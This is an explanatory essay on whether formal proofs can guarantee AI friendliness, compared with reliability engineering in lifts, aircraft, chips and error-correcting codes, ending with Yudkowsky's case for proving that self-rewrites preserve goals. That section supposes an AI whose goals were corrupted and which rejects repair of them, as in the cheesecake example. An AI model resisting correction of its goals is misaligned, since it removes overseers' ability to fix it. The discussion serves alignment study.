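# Can a formal proof guarantee that an AI system is friendly, and how does that standard compare with the reliability of computer hardware?

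## What a proof of friendliness would be, and what reliability means

A friendly AI system is one that reliably acts for the good of people. Most researchers now call this property alignment. Since at least 2005, some researchers have asked whether anyone could prove mathematically that a system is friendly, even if it rewrites its own code. Engineers who build computer chips and aircraft instead accept that parts fail and aim for an acceptably low failure rate. Can a proof give a firmer guarantee than a low failure rate, and does an AI system need that guarantee?

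The question is still open. Dalrymple (2023) wrote in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that scientific models of the world combined with mathematical proofs "may be the answer". The document set out a research area for the British agency ARIA, which moved that area into a broader one in August 2026.

### The vocabulary of proof

A formal proof is a chain of steps from stated axioms, each allowed by a fixed rule, so a program can check the whole proof. Most proofs in journals are looser. They leave gaps for expert readers to fill, and those readers can miss errors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of work on friendliness, gives an example from cryptography in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a proof of its security. Two years later another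 group broke the scheme, because the four-page proof contained an error that nobody had caught.

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. Lean, a widely used system, is both a programming language and a tool for writing proofs. Its checker, called the kernel, is a small part of the system. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, an ordinary Lean proof should depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones built into Lean.

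First-order logic is the standard logic whose "for all" and "there exists" range over objects, but not over sets or properties of objects. "At every moment when the lift moves, its door is closed" is a first-order statement, because it ranges over moments. "The lift still has every property it had before its overhaul" ranges over properties, so it is second-order. A proof in first-order logic is exact, and the name is unrelated to the "first-order approximation" of physics.

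To prove something about how a machine behaves in the world, engineers also need a specification and a world model. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and the world model is a formal description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. Following this pattern, a proof of friendliness would be a formal proof that an AI system meets a specification of acting for the good of people, provided that the world behaves as it does in the world model.

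That proviso belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold, including the axioms, the checker, the compiler, the hardware and the assumptions about the world. Engineers can shrink the trusted base. If they prove a theorem about a processor and its software together, they no longer have to trust their formal description of the processor's instructions, because a serious mistake in it would come to light during the proof. But they cannot eliminate the base entirely. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) points out that something must always be taken on trust.

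### A lift that must not move with its door open

A small case shows how the pieces fit. A lift has a controller, a simple computer that works in cycles. In each cycle it reads a door sensor once and then switches the motor on or off. Let t stand for any cycle, and write:

- Moving(t) for "the motor drives the car in cycle t";
- Reads(t) for "the sensor reads closed in cycle t";
- Closed(t) for "the door is closed in cycle t".

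The specification is that the lift never moves with its door open: for all t, Moving(t) implies Closed(t). There are two premises.

- **Premise 1.** The motor runs only when the sensor reads closed: for all t, Moving(t) implies Reads(t).
- **Premise 2.** The sensor reads closed only when the door is closed: for all t, Reads(t) implies Closed(t).

The derivation runs as follows.

1. Take any cycle, call it c, and suppose Moving(c).
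2. Premise 1 holds for every cycle, so it holds for c: Moving(c) implies Reads(c). Together with the supposition, this gives Reads(c).
3. Premise 2 also holds for c: Reads(c) implies Closed(c). So Closed(c).
4. The supposition Moving(c) has led to Closed(c). Therefore Moving(c) implies Closed(c), whether or not the supposition is true.
5. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 depended on which cycle c was. Therefore, for all t, Moving(t) implies Closed(t).

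The logic is beyond dispute. Whether anyone should step into the lift depends on the premises, and they differ in kind.

Premise 1 is about code. Suppose the program has only one instruction that switches the motor on, this instruction comes after a test of the sensor reading, and the program switches the motor off whenever the test fails. In any cycle, if the sensor reads closed, premise 1 holds whatever the motor does. If the sensor does not read closed, the program has switched the motor off, so Moving(t) is false and premise 1 still holds. This short argument covers every possible sequence of readings, including those no tester would think to try. Larger programs need much longer proofs, but AI systems can now write some of them. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a case in which a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct for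 every possible input.

Such proofs are possible because engineers have built computers to behave like formal objects. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, who also used a lift as an example, observed that a programmer can rely on the manual's account of what an instruction does. (Strictly, premise 1 also takes it for granted that the processor and the motor switch obey the program. Those assumptions go into the trusted base.)

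Nobody can prove premise 2 in this way, because it describes a physical door, switch and wire. Jackson and Zave (1995) give a similar example in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. They assume that no visitor can push the barrier of a zoo turnstile before the turnstile has received its first signal to unlock, and note that a single observation of a visitor doing so would show the assumption to be false. An observation could likewise refute premise 2, so an engineer can only collect evidence for it and estimate its probability.

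It failed at a hospital in Houston, where a lift moved upwards with its doors open and killed a man who was trying to board. Mechanics had tested the lift and returned it to service about 25 hours earlier, and nobody had reported a fault since. *Hazards of Improper Elevator Controller Wiring* (2004), a bulletin from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, traced the death to a wire on the wrong terminal. The wire bypassed the interlock, the circuit that should hold the car still while the doors are open. A proof of premise 1 would not have prevented the death. *Safety device disabled in elevator accident*, from ABC7 New York, covered a New York case in which a mechanic had bypassed the safety circuit on purpose that morning, as mechanics often do during repairs.

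Aircraft software has the same structure. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in slides for a University of Waterloo course, analyse the 1993 crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 at Warsaw. Reverse thrust had to be available when, and only when, the aircraft was moving on the runway. The software detected pulses from the wheels, so the design relied on the wheels turning whenever the aircraft moved on the runway. But an aircraft can slide on a wet runway without its wheels turning.

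Jackson wrote the general pattern as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the facts about the environment (E) and the behaviour of the machine (S) together entail the requirement (R). Any uncertainty about the premises carries over to the conclusion. If engineers have proved premise 1, they have removed the doubt about the code but not the doubt about the door, so if premise 2 is true with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, the lift is safe with at least that probability.

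### Proving the wrong statement

The lift example also has a flawed definition. Moving(t) means that the motor is driving the car, but a passenger cares whether the car is moving. In Jackson's lift, the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so the door could open while the car was still coasting and the theorem would remain true. To rule that out, an engineer would have to rewrite the specification and add a premise about brakes, which would be another premise about the world.

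A proof checker does not check whether a formal statement matches the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, contains code that looks like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but it still compiles. Lean would reject any purported proof of it, but would accept a valid proof of a statement that is true but isn't the intended theorem. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

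In security, a gap between a formal definition and what it is meant to capture can leave a system open to attack. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking a certain encryption system would be as hard as factoring a large number. As MIRI recounts, Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's theorem was correct, but his formal definition of security had left out this kind of attack.

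The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes safety standards, cites a study of 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed. The primary cause was in the specification in 44 per cent of them, and in design and implementation in 15 per cent (IEC, 2022). The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, so the percentages will not carry over to AI. Still, a proof that the code met its specification would not have addressed the largest group of failures. Friendliness is harder to specify than a lift or a cipher, and MIRI's conclusion about it was modest: "If we prove it correct, it might work."

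### Reliability as a number

Safety engineers work with probabilities rather than requiring certainty. The IEC defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its specified safety functions under stated conditions over a stated period. For example, ISO's standard *Lifts (elevators), escalators and moving walks* (2017) sets a target failure measure for each safety function that a lift's electronics carry out.

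A failure probability means little without its unit. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* distinguishes the probability of failure on demand, for a safety function that acts only when called on, from the probability of failure per hour, for one that operates continuously. For an AI system that acts or rewrites itself in stages, the natural unit is the step. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the probability of completing n steps without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Dalrymple and colleagues use this formula for a world model that may be wrong at each step.

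If premise 2 fails once in a million journeys and the lift makes 20 journeys an hour, the failure rate is 2 in 100,000 per hour. Over 10,000 hours, a little more than a year, the lift makes 200,000 journeys, and the chance of at least one failure is about 18 per cent. The argument that self-modifying AI needs proof starts from the fact that a risk that looks negligible per step can be large over a working life.

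Aviation requires a very low failure rate because aircraft are common and their failures can be deadly. The American guidance *AC 25.1309-1* limits catastrophic failure conditions to an average of one in a billion per flight hour. The matching regulation, FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), states that such a failure should not be expected during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. If a thousand aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, they accumulate 50 million hours, and at one in a billion per hour the expected number of catastrophes from any one such condition is 0.05.

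Engineers reach rates like these largely through redundancy, which means giving several parts the same job so that the others can outvote or cover for one that fails. Redundancy depends on the parts failing independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails. Suppose the lift has two door sensors, and each wrongly reads closed on one journey in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are wrong together on one journey in a million. A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once, as a misplaced wire could defeat both sensors. If only a tenth of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, both are wrong together on about one journey in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Design mistakes are especially dangerous because every copy of a faulty program contains the same fault.

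People who check proofs face this problem too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models found a string of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers written by different people, hoping that no two share a bug. According to the Lean Language Reference, even the strictest check still assumes, among other things, that no single bug affects all the checkers. Confidence in a formal proof therefore depends partly on having redundant checkers that fail independently.

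There are three views in this debate. The first is that an AI system that can modify itself, by changing its own code or weights or by building its successor, needs a formal proof that each change preserves its goals. The second is that error correction, which uses extra information to find and undo mistakes, can make AI dependable enough, as it has made hardware dependable. The third, which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hold in *Provably safe systems* (2023), is that people should prove limits on the actions an AI system can take in the world.

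## How computer hardware reaches very low failure rates

In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The text appeared in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*. He assumed that each basic component has a small probability ε of giving the wrong output every time it operates, and that components fail independently.

Small errors of this kind destroy information if nothing corrects them. Von Neumann's example was a circuit that stores one bit (a 0 or a 1) by feeding its output back into its input. In each cycle the bit flips with probability ε, so the probability that it is still right after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. If ε is one in a thousand, the bit has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right after one cycle, but only about a 57 per cent chance after a thousand. As the cycles continue, the probability approaches ½, and no check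 at the end could recover the original bit. A machine therefore has to correct its errors as it runs.

### Majority voting

One way to do this is triple redundancy. Three copies of a circuit do the same job, and a further component, the voter, outputs whatever the majority says. Suppose that each copy outputs a single bit and is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong in two cases:

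- All three copies are wrong, with probability p³.
- Exactly two copies are wrong. Any one of the three could be the copy that is right, so the probability is 3p²(1 − p).

The sum is 3p² − 3p³ + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. For p = 10⁻⁴, this gives 3 × 10⁻⁸ − 2 × 10⁻¹², or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Three copies with a perfect voter are therefore wrong about 3,300 times less often than one copy. (If p is greater than ½, the majority is wrong more often than a single copy.)

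But the voter is also a component. If it errs with probability ε, the final output is wrong when either the majority or the voter is wrong, but not when both are, because the two errors cancel. The probability of a wrong output is then ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). With p still at 10⁻⁴, the results are:

| Voter's error probability | Probability of a wrong output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
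| 10⁻⁶ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0003 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the last row, the voter is no more reliable than the copies, and the whole arrangement is slightly less reliable than a single copy. Von Neumann noted more generally that a machine whose output comes from a single final component cannot be more reliable than that component.

In a long computation, the output of one vote becomes an input to the next. Von Neumann found that if ε is below 1/6 and the signals start out right more often than not, the error probability settles at a stable level, which is roughly ε when ε is small. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error probability approaches ½ and the machine's output becomes worthless, however many rounds of voting the designer adds.

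The figure of 1/6 applies to the most favourable case, in which every component votes on three copies of the same signal. Some components must also combine different signals, and in those the input errors add up. Von Neumann's full construction, which alternates computing with voting, needs ε below 0.0073. Each further step in the longest chain of operations also roughly triples the number of components, so a computation ten steps deep would need about 59,000.

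He therefore proposed a second method, multiplexing, which carries each signal on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as a 1 if nearly all its wires are active and as a 0 if nearly none are. The machine periodically shuffles the wires and takes majority votes in groups of three. If the voters work perfectly and 10 per cent of the wires are wrong, about 2.8 per cent are wrong after one round and 0.23 per cent after two. No single wire decides the result, so the last component's failure rate no longer limits the machine's reliability. If ε is small enough, the designer can make the machine as reliable as desired by using larger bundles.

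The shuffling is meant to keep the errors within each group of three independent. Von Neumann acknowledged that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another, but he kept the simpler assumption of independence for his calculations. As with the lift's two door sensors, even a few common-cause failures would greatly increase the failure rate. If one failure in a hundred struck all three copies at once, the 3 × 10⁻⁸ above would rise to about 10⁻⁶.

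### Codes that locate a wrong bit

Error-correcting codes protect stored data far more cheaply than keeping three copies of it, which would triple the cost of memory. A simpler, related method is the parity bit, an extra bit that records whether the number of 1s in a word is odd or even. If one bit flips, the parity no longer matches, which shows that there is an error but not which bit to correct. *Cosmic challenge* (Brazil, 2021) reports that the Cray-1, an early supercomputer at Los Alamos, recorded 152 parity errors in its first six months.

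A Hamming code, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, solves this with several overlapping parity checks. To store the four data bits 1011, the code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and uses the other positions for check bits:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

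The check bits make the number of 1s even in each of three groups:

- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it. Position 6, for example, is in groups 2 and 4. Suppose the bit in position 6 flips from 1 to 0, making the word 0110001. Group 1 still has two 1s and passes. Group 2 has three and group 4 has one, so both fail. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the memory circuit flips the bit in position 6 and restores the word.

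Two errors defeat this scheme. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 4 fail, so the circuit flips position 5, which was right, and the word now has three wrong bits. Engineers prevent this with single-correct, double-detect memory, which adds one more parity bit to make the number of 1s in the whole word even. A single error makes that number odd, so the circuit corrects the error. Two errors leave it even but still make some of the groups fail, so the circuit reports an error that it cannot correct.

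Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. A 64-bit word needs seven Hamming check bits and one overall parity bit, an overhead of 12.5 per cent, whereas storing two extra copies of the word would add 200 per cent. But if three bits flip, the circuit may treat them as a single flipped bit and change a correct bit without reporting an error.

Brazil reports that in 2016 the computer scientists Leonardo Bautista-Gomez and Simon McIntosh-Smith began scanning the memory of a cluster of 1,000 computer nodes without error-correcting codes to see how often such errors happen. Over a year they detected 55,000 errors. Many affected a single bit, and a code would have corrected them. However, several affected multiple bits, and Bautista-Gomez says a code would have missed those.

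### Failures per billion hours

Chip engineers measure failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. *When zero becomes one* (Pickard, 2024) gives a rate below 50 FIT per megabyte for flip-flops, the basic storage cells inside a processor. At that rate, a megabyte would average more than 2,000 years between errors, and most of those errors would not affect the computation.

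Errors are still common in large systems because they contain so many parts. Researchers at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain exposed graphics processors (GPUs) to a neutron beam about 1.5 billion times as intense as the natural background at ground level. They calculated that an average GPU in ordinary use would make one error every 3.2 years, or about 36,000 FIT. Brazil notes that a supercomputer with 1,800 such GPUs would have an error about every 15 hours.

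The aviation standard, at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for each failure condition, is numerically equal to 1 FIT. It applies to a whole function of the aircraft, such as flight control, and a single computer falls far short of it. If three flight computers each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the aircraft is lost if two of them fail, the risk on a one-hour flight is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 30 times the limit. To meet the standard, each computer would need a failure probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still about 18,000 times the limit for the aircraft.

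This calculation also assumes that all three computers work at take-off. Each computer is about ten times as likely to fail on a ten-hour flight as on a one-hour flight, so two failures are about a hundred times as likely, and the risk per hour is about ten times as high. If one computer had failed unnoticed weeks earlier, one more failure would make the system fail. Redundancy gives very low failure rates only if somebody finds and replaces failed parts in time.

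### Chips that silently give wrong answers

A faulty processor can let a program finish normally but with the wrong output. This is called silent data corruption, and software engineers usually assume that it doesn't happen. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports data from Google's data centres. It estimates that about 5,000 chips in every million have manufacturing defects that the factory tests miss, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 in every million silently corrupt data, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of computer. The researchers treat these numbers as lower bounds because their own tests are incomplete.

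A defective chip produces errors repeatedly. Mitra and colleagues ran many test programs on processors already known to corrupt data and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. They also inserted checks into thousands of real training jobs, covering 1 per cent of the running time, and found a median of 916,000 for defective AI chips. Both rates are far higher than the rate of errors caused by radiation.

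Defective chips are hard to detect. For one type of server, a few days of testing before use found only 12 per cent of the defective machines. Google found most of the rest by testing machines after deployment and investigating suspicious events, and checks inside important software caught the last 10 per cent. When Google sent selected chips back to their makers for analysis, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of cases.

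Roughly speaking, an AI training run on 10,000 chips would include about ten that silently corrupt data. If each erred at the median rate, together they would produce a wrong output every four or five days until somebody removed them. Google's Gemini team made an estimate of a similar order in 2023, that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks (Xia, Xu and colleagues, *TrainSDC*, 2026). In the training of Meta's Llama 3, silent corruption caused 1.4 per cent of unexpected GPU interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). That figure excludes any corruption that nobody noticed.

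Error-correcting memory offers little protection here because many of the faults are in the circuits that do arithmetic. The developers of the Laguna language models found such faults with hash checks, which compare short fingerprints of large blocks of data. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the checks mainly caught corruption from defective GPUs, and training continued once the developers had isolated the fault. The checks also exposed bugs in the training software that would otherwise have caused a slow drift.

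The harm an error does depends on where it occurs. Xia and colleagues corrupted the training of two small language models. In 1 per cent of training steps they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers, then compared each model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) with that of an undisturbed run. Errors in some parts of the network caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the calculations that determine which words the model attends to caused only a small jump but did the most lasting damage. An engineer watching the loss for sudden jumps could therefore miss the most damaging errors.

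Their remedy, selective redundancy, performs the vulnerable attention calculations twice and compares fingerprints of the results. It uses safeguards that need less computation for the other calculations. In tests on two larger models, with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, training stayed close to normal and running time rose by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. The researchers injected far more errors than would occur in a working data centre. They also assumed that each fault is transient, so that a second run is unlikely to repeat the error.

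### The Qantas upset of 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched nose down while cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

Popular accounts often blame a cosmic ray. Brazil writes that investigators traced the problem to a "single-event upset", a bit flipped by a particle, and that cosmic radiation was "most likely" the cause. According to a highlighted quotation in Pickard's article, investigators concluded that the dives were "probably due to soft errors caused by cosmic particles", but the main text says only that particles may have been the cause.

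The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found "insufficient evidence" to determine whether a particle strike was involved. The investigators considered software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely, so a particle remains a possible trigger. But the same fault had occurred only two other times in over 128 million hours of operation, and one of those involved the same unit. The investigators thought a rare trigger had probably acted on a slightly susceptible component.

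More importantly, the fault became dangerous despite redundancy because of how the flight control computers compared the sensor readings. The aircraft had three units measuring its angle to the airflow, and two worked normally throughout the flight. When all three agreed, the computers used the average reading from units 1 and 2. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single false reading, but it could fail if a second came 1.2 seconds after the first. That happened on this flight, and the computers commanded a dive.

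The weakness was in the part of the system that does the job of von Neumann's voter. Airbus had not found it through reviews, a safety assessment, tests or simulations when it developed the system in the early 1990s. In over 28 million flight hours, the weakness had caused no other such dive. That rate is within the certification limit for a "hazardous" failure, which is looser than the limit for a catastrophic one. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

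### Design faults and the turn to proof

Running the same calculation on several chips and taking the majority answer can correct errors caused by a particle strike or a manufacturing defect, because these affect only particular chips. It can't correct a design fault, which is in every copy. In 1994 Intel admitted that its Pentium processor, then in millions of computers, gave wrong results for some divisions. Three Pentiums doing one of those divisions would all have produced the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would not have caught the error. Intel wrote off $475 million to cover the cost, according to a press report cited in *Machines Reasoning About Machines* (Moore, 2015).

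Intel's rival AMD was then developing its K5 processor and wanted to know whether its own method of division worked. Testing could not settle this, because Moore calculates that even Tianhe-2, a supercomputer of the 2010s, would need about 8 × 10²⁴ years to try every case. In 1995, before AMD manufactured the chip, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used a theorem-proving program to show that the method was correct for every pair of numbers in the chip's format with a nonzero divisor, and for every way of rounding. The proof took 1,200 lemmas, or intermediate results.

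Division has a clear specification. The international standard for computer arithmetic requires the chip to return the exact quotient, rounded. Moore says hardware companies have adopted formal proof more readily than others partly because they have such clear specifications, and partly because a mistake is very expensive to fix once the chips are made.

A proof about a description of the chip is useful only if the description matches the design. AMD therefore wrote a program to translate its design files into the prover's language, and compared the translation with its own simulator on hundreds of millions of test calculations. AMD later used this method to verify the basic arithmetic of later processors. Another chip maker, Centaur, reran all its proofs every night to catch mistakes designers had made the day before. Its engineers found one bug that would have shown up in only four of 2¹⁶⁰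 possible tests.

A few years before the Pentium affair, researchers had verified a complete processor. *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof* (Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann, 1994) describes a general-purpose 32-bit chip and a machine-checked proof of its design. The researchers wrote two descriptions of the chip. One states how each instruction should change the processor's memory and registers, as a programmer would see it. The other is the netlist, a complete list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them.

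The main theorem is that, for any starting state and any number of instructions, there is some number of clock cycles after which the netlist gives the same result as carrying out those instructions. The two numbers differ because one instruction takes several clock cycles. The theorem assumes that nobody resets, pauses or tests the chip during those cycles. The researchers also proved that a suitable sequence of inputs brings the chip into a proper starting state.

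The proof has at least six million elementary steps, far too many for a person to check. Even the statement of the theorem, with the definitions needed to understand it, fills more than 1,100 lines. After more than two years of testing, the researchers had found no flaw in the chip, which was manufactured in 1991. But they warned that "any physical flaws could invalidate everything", because the theorem is about the netlist and a real chip can have a broken wire. They had designed the chip so that they could test each copy thoroughly.

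### Proving that redundancy works

Proof and redundancy deal with different faults, and engineers can combine them by proving that a redundant system tolerates faults of a stated kind. In *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (2007), Perry, Mackey and colleagues did this for programs on a processor that can suffer transient faults. They observed that earlier researchers had proposed many fault-tolerance schemes without proving that any worked.

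The first step was to define the faults exactly. Under this definition, at most one fault occurs while the program runs. It can change one value to any other, either in a processor register (a small, fast storage cell) or in the queue of data waiting to go to memory. Memory is assumed never to fail, because error-correcting codes protect it.

The program carries out every calculation twice, in a "green" and a "blue" version that use separate values. Suppose it has to store the number 5 at address 256. The green version puts the number and the address in the queue. The blue version recalculates both, and the processor compares the two pairs. If they match, it writes the number to memory, and if they don't, it signals a fault. The comparison and the write are a single instruction, because a fault between two separate instructions could corrupt the number after the check.

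Perry and colleagues proved that if a single fault occurs while a program that follows their rules is running, either the program's output is exactly what it would have been without the fault, or the processor signals a fault and everything written up to then is correct. They also proved that the processor never signals a fault when none has occurred. They did these proofs on paper rather than with a proof checker. The scheme detects faults but does not repair them. In simulations, the protected programs took 34 per cent longer to run, much less than the doubling one might expect.

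The rules are needed because a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can remove the redundancy. It normally does repeated calculations only once, so here it would merge the green and blue values, and a single fault would then corrupt both sides of the comparison. An automatic check of the finished code catches this mistake.

*Reasoning about Control Flow in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Perry and Walker, 2007) identifies the same danger when a fault sends a program to the wrong instruction. In their scheme, the program records its intended destination before each jump and compares that record with its actual location on arrival. If the program copies the record from the jump address instead of loading it separately, a fault that corrupts the address just before the copy also corrupts the record, and the comparison passes. Their proof covers jumps to the beginning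 of the wrong block of code but not jumps into the middle of one.

A guarantee of this kind holds only if the actual faults match the ones the proof assumes. Both Princeton proofs assume a single transient fault, but the defective chips in Google's data centres err repeatedly. Suppose that a chip's adder always gives the same wrong answer for a certain pair of numbers. The green and blue calculations would both use that adder, so both would produce the same wrong sum and the processor would write it to memory.

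## The case that a self-modifying AI needs proof

When a chip gives wrong answers, an engineer who knows the right answers can find the fault and replace the chip. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued that an AI system that rewrites itself may have no such engineer, because it does its own repairs and a bad rewrite could change what it treats as a fault. He concluded that each rewrite must be far safer than ordinary testing could show, and that formal proof might make this possible. He made the argument in mailing-list posts from 2005, a book chapter published in 2008 and online discussions up to 2013.

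### How small risks add up

The argument concerns an AI that makes a very long series of changes to itself. Yudkowsky usually gave a billion as an illustrative number. Most changes would be minor, such as a faster way to search a list, but some could accidentally alter the system's goals. A commenter on Yudkowsky's (2008) blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* gave the example of an arithmetic overflow, an error that occurs when a number is too large for the space that stores it. In the example, the overflow raises the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰, so that cheesecake outweighs everything else.

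Such an AI would have no reason to undo the error. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people live. An AI that judges changes by its present goals would protect those goals in the same way, whether they were good or bad. The cheesecake-loving AI would reject a repair to its goals because it would predict that the repaired version would make less cheesecake. It would still fix bugs that made it worse at getting cheesecake.

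The argument therefore treats a corrupted goal as permanent. Let p be the probability that a single change corrupts the goals, and suppose that this probability is the same for every change, whatever happened at earlier ones. By the formula for n independent steps, the goals survive n changes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718, so the risk depends almost entirely on the product pn. With a billion changes, the results are:

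| Risk per change (p) | pn | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | about 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | about 0.1% |

If an AI met aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on the chance of failure each time it modified itself, it would be more likely than not to lose its goals over a billion changes. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion.

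Yudkowsky sometimes put the point more strongly, writing that over a billion modifications any independent probability of failure would add up to nearly 1. The table shows that this is false for p = 10⁻¹². The total risk is small if pn is small, and there are several ways to achieve that. The AI could make fewer changes, or the risk per change could fall over time. In a 2013 discussion, a critic pointed out that if the first change carries a risk of 1 per cent, the next 0.1 per cent, the next 0.01 per cent and so on, the total stays below 2 per cent however many changes follow. Another participant doubted that the risk would fall so fast, since people or weaker AI systems would have to solve many problems for the AI between changes. Others have proposed correcting errors as they arise, or using martingales, a tool from probability theory, to bound the total risk.

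Yudkowsky accepted that proof was only one possible way to make self-modification reliable. He wrote that if statistical methods could achieve a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per modification, and their assumptions were true, he would take it and "not be picky about the source", but he doubted that the assumptions would hold.

With testing alone, a tester would need about three trillion trials without a failure, or 3,000 for each of the billion changes, to be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than 10⁻¹². This is because, if p were 10⁻¹², that many trials would pass without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. The trials would also have to resemble the changes the AI will make and the situations it will meet afterwards, which is hard to arrange for a system that keeps becoming more capable. A critic replied that statisticians can often reach very high confidence from modest samples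 when a problem has a known structure. That is true, but someone must then show that the problem has that structure.

Careful judgement might not be enough either. Supporters of the argument imagined a person whose mind is a computer program, and who edits it billions of times to become more intelligent while trying to keep the same values. They expected that the person would either end up with different values or realise how safe each edit had to be and stop. The thought experiment illustrates the premise, but it is not evidence of how often such edits would go wrong.

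### Why a long proof can be as reliable as a short one

If a person reasoning informally makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, an argument of ten steps has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake, and an argument of 10,000 steps almost certainly contains one. Small chances of error would therefore accumulate in informal reasoning about a billion rewrites, just as they would in the rewrites themselves.

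In a formal proof, a checker tests every step against the same fixed rules. In a September 2005 post that MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky wrote that if the axioms are consistent (free of contradictions), a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the extra steps add "no independent sources of failure". He made the same claim for ten billion steps in the 2008 chapter. In the 2005 post he also wrote that certainty is not the critical property of such a proof, since nobody can be sure that the axioms are consistent.

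Consistent axioms guarantee the truth of only certain kinds of theorem. One example is a theorem that a program never performs a forbidden operation, whatever its input. If this were false, the program would perform the operation on some input, and running it on that input would show this. Axioms that include basic arithmetic can prove the result of any such run, so they would prove both the theorem and a counterexample to it, which would make them inconsistent. For more complicated claims, the axioms have to be true as well as consistent.

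A proof can still fail, but most of the possible causes are shared by every rewrite. If an axiom is false or the checker has a bug, every proof is in doubt. Let q be the probability of an error in this shared foundation, and assume that such an error means the goals are lost. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ. If q is 10 per cent and p is zero, the total risk is 10 per cent however many times the AI rewrites itself. If q is the same but p is 10⁻⁹, a billion rewrites raise the total risk to about 67 per cent.

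When every step in a series must succeed, the series is less likely to fail if its steps fail together than if they fail independently. This reverses the usual advice about redundancy, which works best when failures are independent. Ten steps that each have a 10 per cent chance of failure will include at least one failure about 65 per cent of the time if the failures are independent, but only 10 per cent of the time if all ten steps fail together or not at all.

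The computer that runs the checker adds a small independent risk, since a hardware error could make the checker accept a bad proof. Repeating each check on separate machines would reduce that risk.

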